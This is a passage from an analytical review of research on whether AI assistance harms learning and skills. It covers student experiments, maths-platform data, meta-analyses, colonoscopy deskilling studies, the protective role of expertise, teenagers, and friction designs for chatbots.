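| Bastani and colleagues (GPT Base) | Practise maths already taught | Part of a 90-minute lesson | Immediate | −0.2 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Write code with a new library | As fast as possible | Immediate | −0.74 |
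| Barcaui | Prepare a presentation | Students' choice over two weeks | 45 days later | −0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Study a new topic and write an essay | 35 minutes at most | Immediate and a week later | +0.28, then +0.21 |

The delay before testing can't explain the pattern, since AI users did worse on two immediate tests and better on a third. A more promising explanation is that AI did different parts of the work in different studies. The Turkish pupils needed to practise solving maths problems for their exam, and GPT Base could solve the problems for them. At Middlebury, the test covered facts and concepts. A student who let ChatGPT write her essay missed some writing practice, but she could use the time to read about carbon capture, which helped her more on the test.

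The learners also had different needs. A teacher had just reviewed the topic with the Turkish pupils, so there was less for a chatbot to explain. Nobody had taught the Middlebury students their topic, and they got only 30% of the questions right on a short test beforehand, so they had more to gain from an AI system's explanations.

Time spent on the work probably matters too. The Middlebury students studied for about as long with AI as without it, whereas Barcaui's ChatGPT users reported studying for little more than half as many hours as his control group. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues of Chinese secondary pupils, in which the loss from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but took as long as those without it did just as well in exams. But time isn't the whole explanation, because Shen and Tamkin's AI users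 learned less despite working for about as long as the others.

The rewards also fit the pattern. Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct test answers, while the programmers earned nothing extra for understanding Trio. The Turkish pupils had a reason to learn for the exam, but they could also raise their grade immediately by copying.

Chance may explain some of the differences in effect size. In an earlier pilot with 20 programmers, Shen and Tamkin found a loss of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice as large as in the main experiment. Small studies often exaggerate effects, and both of the large losses in the table come from groups of fewer than 50.

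The four experiments differ in at least four ways, so nobody can say how much each difference matters. Researchers could test the differences one at a time. For example, they could repeat the Trio experiment but pay students for every correct quiz answer, or repeat the Middlebury experiment but let students leave as soon as they finish the essay. I expect the second change would alter the result more, since most students have other things to do.

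### Maths practice before and after ChatGPT

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Sina Rismanchian and colleagues looked for signs of how students use AI outside experiments. They used 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online platform for learning maths. They couldn't see who used AI, so they compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot and copy the answer back in seconds, with graph problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

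After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, older students began to spend less and less time on word problems compared with graph problems:

| Students | Change in relative time on word problems after 11 quarters |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 (ages 10 to 11) | No detectable change |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

The age pattern makes sense if AI is the cause, since older students do more work unsupervised and can use chatbots more freely. The researchers also used 12.2 million response times from a college placement test on the same platform to check whether students had just become quicker at word problems. The relative time on word problems fell by about 12% on unsupervised tests but didn't change on supervised ones.

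Comparing word problems with graph problems gives much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because many things have changed since 2022. A new curriculum or less motivated students should affect both kinds of problem, so those effects would largely cancel out. In high school and college, students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems before ChatGPT, so their later speedup isn't the continuation of an old trend. It is hard to think of a cause other than AI that would make students faster at word problems from late 2022 onwards, and only when unsupervised.

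The evidence that students learned less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly chosen questions on supervised placement tests. By the end of the period, the odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25% relative to the odds for graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have got a word problem right, about 53% did. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall, so the true effect could be large or almost zero.

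On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only plausible explanation for scores falling on supervised tests and rising on unsupervised ones. But students using AI during unsupervised tests would be enough to explain the rise, and the fall could have a separate cause. For example, if students' reading had got worse since the pandemic, they would do worse on supervised word problems but could hide it on unsupervised ones by asking a chatbot. The researchers found no sign that supervised scores on the two kinds of problem were already diverging before ChatGPT, which counts against this explanation, but their records begin only in mid-2020, so there was little time for a divergence to show.

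The study times and the test scores also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether those who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed. AI could also have lowered the scores by helping students cheat on the first placement test, which they usually take unsupervised. ALEKS assigns practice based on the results of that test, so students who cheated may have missed lessons they needed. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

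The study is strong evidence that AI has changed how older students do maths homework, and moderate evidence that they have learned less as a result.

### What the meta-analyses measure

Meta-analyses of AI and learning mostly report benefits, often large ones. Fan cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, in which ChatGPT improved students' performance by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes report a median effect of 0.1 across 747 randomised trials in education, so ChatGPT would be one of the most successful educational interventions ever if the gain were in what students could do alone.

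But performance isn't the same as learning, and the choice of outcome can reverse a result. In a meta-analysis, the Turkish pupils' practice scores would count as a benefit from GPT Base of about 0.5 standard deviations, while their exam scores would count as a harm of 0.2. Both figures are correct, but the practice scores partly measure GPT-4's ability at maths. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations.

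Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) update *LLAMA LIMA*, a meta-analysis of AI in maths education, every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and finds an average benefit of 0.52 standard deviations, with a 95% credible interval from 0.32 to 0.72. An earlier version found a benefit of 0.42 and substantial signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish successes more often than failures. The latest version finds no evidence of it.

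This is good evidence that lessons involving AI can help pupils learn maths, but much weaker evidence about pupils who ask for answers at home. The benefit was larger when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons than when it replaced them, and larger in groups, tutoring or teacher-led settings than when pupils worked individually. The analysis also allows studies in which only teachers used AI, to prepare lessons.

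*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found that the benefit didn't differ significantly with the type of test or the length of the study. This may not rule out the possibility that AI help during tests raised the scores, because comparing types of test doesn't necessarily separate students who had AI during the test from those who didn't.

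Some of this literature is unreliable. In 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis that reported substantial benefits from ChatGPT and became one of the most cited on the subject. Strohmaier and colleagues recount that another team reanalysed the same data within six days and found considerable publication bias. The journal retracted the paper almost a year later, in April 2026. Strohmaier and colleagues also report that O'Neill audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education and found serious problems in every one.

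### Can learners tell?

In Klein and Klein's third definition, people with a hollowed mind mistake access to information for ability. Some of these experiments asked learners how much they thought they had learned, and the answers were mixed.

The Turkish pupils with GPT Base learned less and did worse on the exam, but didn't think they had. Those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better. About half of the people in the Java experiment said they understood the code they had written with AI as well as the code they had written alone.

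The programmers learning Trio judged their learning more accurately, since those with AI reported learning less than the others did. At Middlebury, students who had been allowed to use AI guessed that it had raised their scores on the later test by 3.0 percentage points, close to the estimated 3.9. Students who had gone without AI overestimated its effect the most, guessing that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points.

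## Do people lose skills they already had, and does expertise protect them?

People do lose skills they stop practising, but there is little direct evidence that AI has caused anyone to lose one. Most experiments on AI and learning can't show such a loss because they study people who haven't yet mastered the skill, such as pupils learning percentages. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, on colonoscopy.

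### Fewer growths found without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the detection rates of 19 doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021, the centres installed a system that marks suspected growths on the video screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others at random, so the doctors still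 did many examinations without it.

In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the drop.

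This system marks spots on images but doesn't supply reasoning. The doctor still has to steer the camera, decide what a marked spot is and remove it if necessary. Even if AI caused the whole drop, the result is mainly about visual attention, so it is only weak evidence about people who let a chatbot build their arguments.

### What else could explain the drop?

The study had no comparison group, and AI wasn't the only change that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382.

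Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the doctors may have missed more growths because they were rushed or tired. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the extra ones partly replaced screening examinations the doctors were no longer doing. Their total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

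The more serious possibility is that the patients changed. People who had been on a waiting list may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas. The researchers could adjust only for what they had recorded, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remain. She also notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

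The results from the days with AI also point to a cause other than lost skill. With the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it in the autumn. In an earlier trial, the same system had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken them to about 34%. Losing the ability to work unaided doesn't easily explain why they did so badly with help. Detection both with and without the system would have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had started waiting for marks on the screen instead of searching. But the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

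The drop was also very uneven. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the overall drop came from the five women, who did about a quarter of the examinations. The two centres with the highest starting rates also fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why those two centres fell the most, but not why the average fell, unless all four centres happened to have unusually high rates that autumn.

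The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is almost exactly the proportion by which the detection rate fell. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the fall in adenomas per examination was not statistically significant, and finds this hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. This criticism is weaker than it looks, because adenomas per examination is a noisier measure than the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but these are often larger and easier to see, so a slightly less careful doctor might still find them.

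### Lost skill or lost attention?

Even if AI was to blame, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, not many fewer than before, so they were hardly out of practice. Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, "skill reallocation", in which doctors who trust AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing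 every part of the bowel lining and deciding what to do about the growths. This is plausible, but the study doesn't show that the doctors got better at anything.

A missed adenoma harms the patient equally whether the doctor was unskilled or inattentive, but the remedies differ. An inattentive doctor may need only a reminder that the AI is off, while one who has lost the skill needs retraining. To distinguish the two, researchers could tell a random half of the doctors, on days without AI, that a colleague will review their recordings. If those doctors' detection rates returned to normal, they hadn't lost the skill.

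### Studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma:

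| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than before and three less often. The confidence interval for this group narrowly rules out a loss as large as the Polish one, but it allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would still matter to patients.

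Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore be temporary, which would fit a lapse in attention much better than a lost skill. However, most hospitals that buy an AI system will want to keep it, so their doctors will be more like the Polish ones.

The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. They entered the last phase about 17 months after the first, and doctors normally improve with that much practice. Most of the rise in the table came from doctors with higher rates doing a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. The researchers found almost no improvement after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. AI could have slowed their progress, or they may already have learned most of what practice could teach them. Nobody can tell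 which without a group of similar doctors who never had AI.

A longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), followed colonoscopies at one hospital for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got even better. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included people who had developed the AI system.

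A detection rate also doesn't always show what doctors are missing. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. It suggests that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned patients to rooms, so the rooms without AI may have received more patients with cancer. Neither explanation implies that the doctors had lost skill.

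### What happens to unused skills?

The case for worrying about deskilling rests more on older research about people who stop practising altogether than on colonoscopy studies. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 articles. People had lost almost nothing within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice they performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse, so the average person did worse than about 92% of people had at the start. Skills that mainly involved thinking decayed more than physical ones.

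These figures probably overstate how much skill a professional would lose by using AI. The studies generally tested people who had recently completed training, and someone who has done a job for 20 years should forget more slowly. AI users also rarely stop using a skill completely. An accountant who has AI draft her reports still reads and corrects them, which exercises her knowledge of accounting, though it may not keep her from getting worse at writing a report from scratch.

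Pilots are a closer comparison because they have worked alongside automation for decades. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

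This matches Arthur's finding that mental skills decay faster, and suggests that people can keep a skill by thinking along with a machine, even if the machine does the work. But Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots before their careers in automated cockpits, so some may never have been good at the mental tasks. The evidence on pilots' manual skills is also mixed. Budzyń and two colleagues, replying to van de Sande and other correspondents, cite a study in which heavy automation had weakened those skills.

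In a 2024 theoretical paper, Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argued that if AI assistance erodes a skill, people may not notice. A radiologist normally notices she is getting worse when she makes more mistakes. If AI catches those mistakes, her results stay good and she has no reason to practise. The paper doesn't test this idea, but researchers could do so by asking doctors to estimate their unaided detection rate, then measuring it.

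Trainees face a different risk, which medical educators call "never-skilling". A doctor who trains with AI from her first day may never learn to work without it. Studies of deskilling would miss this problem because she has no detection rate from before AI to compare with. The little evidence from colonoscopy is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later examinations than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have accounted for the difference.

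### Does anyone lose the ability to reason?

Klein and Klein's strongest claim is about reasoning in general, and the colonoscopy studies don't measure that. In her 2026 review, Fan found no study that linked people's use of a general-purpose assistant to their own later unaided ability on any meaningful scale.

The closest study she describes is a 2026 one by Yao, which used records from competitive programming, where people regularly solve problems under contest conditions. People whose practice records suggested that they relied on AI improved less than others if they used it as a substitute for their own work, but not if they used it as a complement.

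Yao's result fits the pattern in experiments on learning, where people who ask for explanations do better than those who ask for answers. But smaller gains don't show that anyone lost skill, and the programmers chose how to use AI. Some may have started copying solutions because they had lost interest in the contests and stopped caring about improving. Programming is also a much narrower skill than reasoning, so even a clear decline in programming skill wouldn't show that people had become worse at judging a political argument or a medical diagnosis.

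### Does AI level novices and amplify experts?

Klein and Klein argue that AI's effect on people depends on how much they already know. On routine tasks it is a "leveler", because it lets beginners produce work they couldn't have done alone. On difficult, ambiguous tasks it is an "amplifier" that helps only experts, who know enough to direct it and reject its mistakes.

The first half of this claim has good support. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, AI raised the productivity of inexperienced customer-support agents by about 30% or more, and weaker writers improved more than stronger ones. In experiments with 4,867 software developers, those with AI completed 26% more tasks, and junior developers benefited most. However, these studies measured output, and a beginner whose work looks as good as an expert's hasn't necessarily become more capable.

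On whether expertise protects people, Klein and Klein rely heavily on an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Those with below-average scores beforehand improved by 43%, and those with above-average scores by 17%. The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, in which consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to give the right answer than those without it.

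This 19-point drop is the average difference between all the consultants who used AI on that task and those who didn't. Klein and Klein say that novices suffered the drop while experts who could recognise the flawed suggestions succeeded, but the figure isn't a comparison of novices with experts, and everyone in the experiment was a professional consultant. The result is better evidence that professional experience often fails to protect people from bad advice.

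Their other main source is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Working together beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better than the AI, but was 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

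Vaccaro and colleagues compared people with AI systems, not novices with experts, although Klein and Klein interpret this finding as evidence about expertise. By this measure, a chess grandmaster would be a "novice" because the chess program on her phone plays better than she does. The meta-analysis suggests that experts could stop improving the result once AI overtakes them. Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate today's chatbots, and their results varied enormously, so the averages may not apply to current AI.

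In a 2024 experiment, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave some doctors GPT-4 to help with difficult diagnoses. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors' expertise didn't help them recognise when GPT-4's answers were better than their own.

A study of mammograms is better evidence that expertise protects people, because it compared professionals with different amounts of experience. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were wrong. When the suggestions were right, all the radiologists were correct about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and 45% among the most experienced, so even the most experienced lost almost half of their accuracy.

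Colonoscopy studies differ on which doctors benefit from AI. In Norway, it helped less experienced doctors find more polyps but made no detectable difference to experienced ones. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial that used the same make of system and the same experience cutoff of 1,000 colonoscopies, found the opposite. Experts' detection rates rose from 47.3% to 59.9%, while the others' did not change significantly. The Danish trial had only 795 patients, so it may have included too few examinations by non-experts to detect a benefit.

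Expertise could help people catch an AI system's mistakes without helping them keep their own skills while using it. The Polish doctors were all highly experienced, so if AI did cause their detection rates to fall, experience didn't prevent it. Experts also have more skill to lose than beginners do.

### Are teenagers at special risk?

Klein and Klein think adolescents are especially vulnerable, partly because good judgment develops late. They cite research suggesting that children aged about 11 to 14 can notice simple contradictions and ask whether an answer is true, but struggle to judge the quality of evidence. At about 15 to 18, they get better at weighing conflicting sources and asking why someone presented the facts in a particular way.

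This is a good reason to expect younger teenagers to miss more of a chatbot's mistakes, but growing up isn't enough to fix the problem. Klein and Klein cite work by the Stanford History Education Group on how easily unreliable websites fool young people. In a related study, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew asked ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates to judge websites. The historians had doctorates and mature brains, but unreliable sites often fooled them too. The fact-checkers did much better because they quickly left each site to find out who was behind it, a technique teenagers can also learn.

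The argument about the brain is more speculative. Because the prefrontal cortex is still developing in adolescence, Klein and Klein infer that relying on AI then could disrupt its development. They cite research on how the brain matures, but that research doesn't show that using AI changes the process. A brain that adapts easily to having AI might also adapt just as easily to losing it. For the harm to be permanent, teenagers would have to miss some kind of practice that they couldn't make up later.

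Direct evidence about age is weak. On the ALEKS maths platform, high school and college students sped up much more than younger children after ChatGPT's release, but older students also have more freedom to use chatbots. Turkish high school pupils lost less by using GPT Base than adult programmers lost by using AI to learn Trio, but the tasks, tests and AI systems were too different to show that adults are more vulnerable.

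A fair test would be to teach the same unfamiliar subject to 15-year-olds and 30-year-olds, randomly give half of each group a chatbot, and test everyone without it a year later. If using the chatbot lowered the teenagers' scores more than the adults', teenagers would be at greater risk. Researchers would need further studies to find out whether differences in the brain explained the gap, because teenagers may also have less experience of studying on their own, or care less about the subject.

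## Does making AI answers harder to get keep people thinking?

If people stop thinking because AI answers are effortless, then making the answers slower or more awkward to get should start them thinking again. Designers call any added delay or effort friction. Researchers can assign friction at random, so it is a good way to test whether effortless access causes the harm. In the picture-copying experiments, a two-second wait made people memorise more. The results with AI are less consistent.

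### Charging for hints

The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues comes close to testing this directly, because two of its groups differed only in the price of help. In each puzzle, people had to find the one order of six objects that fitted five rules. The 124 participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without hints, then alone again for about eight minutes. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one random object, so its hints were never wrong. In the middle phase, a solved puzzle earned 15 cents. A hint cost 1.5 cents in one of these groups and 2.7 cents in the other.

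| Condition | People | Average hints | Gain in correctly placed objects per minute | Seconds per puzzle in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| Expensive hints | 39 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap hints | 43 | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 |

The gains are in the order that the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Of the 82 people who could buy hints, 33 never did, while at least one must have bought more than 20. With so much variation, a difference this large in the number of hints bought would arise by chance about one time in seven. A difference in gains as large as the one between the cheap-hint group and the no-AI group would arise by chance about one time in five.

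The difference in speed between the cheap-hint and expensive-hint groups is better supported (p < 0.01). It is the study's best evidence that friction helps, even when the friction is as small as an extra 1.2 cents. But speed was one of several measures, and Wu and colleagues tested it within minutes of removing the hints.

### Working alone before asking

Someone who does well in the last phase may have improved, or may have been good at puzzles all along. Wu and colleagues used a Bayesian model to separate the two. It treats ability as a hidden quantity that affects both accuracy and speed:

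- Initial ability (θ₁) raises accuracy and shortens solving time in the first phase, with some random noise.
- Later ability (θ₃) does the same in the last phase.
- The change in skill (δ) is the difference between them, so θ₃ = θ₁ + δ.
- The change depends on initial ability and on "solo share", the fraction of time on each puzzle that a person spent working before first asking for help. In symbols, δ = α₀ + α₁θ₁ + α₂ × solo share + noise.

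One unit in the estimates below is roughly one standard deviation of initial ability. Given the model and the data, each quantity has a 95% probability of lying within its interval.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in skill (α₀) | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.85 |
| Extra gain for higher initial ability (α₁) | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| Extra gain for higher solo share (α₂) | 0.125 | 0.002 to 0.246 |
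| The same, after adding the price of hints to the model | 0.114 | −0.017 to 0.245 |
| Extra gain for more hints, in a model without solo share | 0.0004 | −0.122 to 0.124 |

Almost everyone improved, and the weakest solvers improved most. People whose solo share was one standard deviation above average gained an extra 0.125, about a fifth of the average gain. The number of hints people bought was unrelated to how much they improved. Wu and colleagues conclude that improvement depends on how much people think for themselves rather than how often they ask for help.

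That may be true, but the estimate for solo share is not robust. Its interval barely excludes zero, and includes zero once the model accounts for the price of hints. The 75 people who never used a hint all have a solo share of 100%, so the estimate depends heavily on the other 49. Those 49 also chose when to ask for hints, and the ones who found the puzzles hardest probably asked earliest. The first phase had too few puzzles to fully account for that.

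The model doesn't test the effect of price either. A higher price is supposed to help by making people work alone for longer, so controlling for solo share removes much of that effect. None of the four versions Wu and colleagues compared includes price without solo share.

### A penalty or a reminder?

A larger experiment suggests that making answers harder to get may not be enough. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Everyone except a control group with no AI had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if they explicitly asked for it.

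One group earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only general guidance from it, 5 if they had asked it for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. A second group saw messages between problems that described how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their skills, and encouraged them to reflect on whether they understood. A third group got both the scoring penalty and the messages, and a fourth got neither.

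The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for full answers (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on the test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). If people would have solved 60% of the test problems without the messages, they would solve about 69% with them. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points changed either outcome, even though people who asked for the answer lost nine-tenths of their reward.

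Perhaps the points mattered too little to them. But the messages worked without making answers harder to get, so some of these people probably relied on the assistant because they hadn't considered what they lost by doing so. The messages could also have made people try harder on the test, so part of the improvement may have come from effort rather than ability. And a reminder that works for one session may stop working once people get used to it.

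### Answering first, or waiting

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were right. In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In the others, people had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

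When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people agreed with it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% of the time with friction. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary versions and 27% with friction, compared with 49% for people who had no AI, so friction restored a little under half of the lost accuracy.

Friction didn't make people more accurate overall, however. Across all the meals, they found the right ingredient 56% of the time without it and 57% with it. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that friction lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If those figures are accurate, friction would do more harm than good when the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. Current systems are often much more reliable than that, though the case for friction as a way to preserve people's skills doesn't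 depend on the AI being wrong.

Users found the versions with friction more complex, but said they would like to use them frequently almost as much as the ordinary versions (3.62 compared with 3.78 on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance). Only people high in need for cognition clearly preferred the ordinary versions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that these people also benefited most from the friction. If so, friction would do less for people low in need for cognition, who Klein and Klein think are most at risk. But when the AI was wrong, friction raised the low group's success at finding the ingredient from 9% to 26%, almost as much as the high group's (8% to 29%).

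The three kinds of friction had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Clicking for a suggestion is also roughly what people do when they ask a chatbot a question. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat window and ask, and they still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, some with planted errors. Before the final review, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if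 a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

People who looked for assumptions over-relied on the AI least, and those who considered changes over-relied most. That was the only statistically significant difference in over-reliance, so neither exercise was clearly better than no friction. Participants still thought considering changes was more helpful.

Making people wait can also backfire when they are short of time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. They varied when a chatbot was available, and scored the essays mainly on how many valid arguments they contained:

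| Chatbot available | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With only ten minutes, people who had to wait for the chatbot did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, they did better, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. Those who got the chatbot late made as many arguments as those who never had it, and their essays were significantly less one-sided. Starting an essay alone and then asking AI for the other side therefore looks like a good approach, at least for people with time to spare. Starting alone may also help people learn. Zhi and colleagues cite a maths experiment by Harsh Kumar and colleagues in which AI explanations helped most when students had attempted the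 problems first.

### When friction costs more than doing the work

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six kinds of friction on 24 people, who each wrote eight short paragraphs. In one version, the chatbot answered only prompts of at least 20 words. In another, its answer was visible only while people held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys, which kept both hands busy and made copying impractical. In a third, the chatbot responded only with questions.

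All six versions increased workload and frustration compared with an ordinary chatbot. Writing with them also took longer on average than writing without AI. One participant said that writing 100 words to get 50 back was "not a good trade-off".

People later recalled 38% of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot and 88% of what they had written alone. The chatbot that only asked questions raised recall to about 78%. The version that made people draft their own answer first was the least frustrating but the only one that didn't improve recall. The other versions may have worked mainly by making the AI's text harder to use, so that people wrote more of the paragraph themselves. Recall doesn't show how well people reasoned.

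Making AI help harder to get can also discourage students from using it when it would be useful. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compared several ways of offering students AI feedback on study materials they had drafted. When students had to ask for feedback, they skipped it for 99% of their drafts. When the system gave them suggestions and asked them to choose which to act on, they chose at least one for 63% of drafts. The second design still required students to do something with the feedback, but they didn't have to ask for it first.

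### Tutors that hold back the answer

Most AI tutors add friction by giving a hint where an ordinary chatbot would give the answer. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, pupils whose chatbot gave hints did not do detectably better or worse on the exam than pupils without AI.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) got a much better result with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. On tests taken straight afterwards, the median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor as with the class. The typical student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour in class. The instructors had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time.

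This is impressive evidence for a carefully built tutor, but it doesn't test the effect of friction, because no group had a chatbot that simply gave answers. Students could also work at their own pace and get immediate replies to their questions, which are benefits of easy access.

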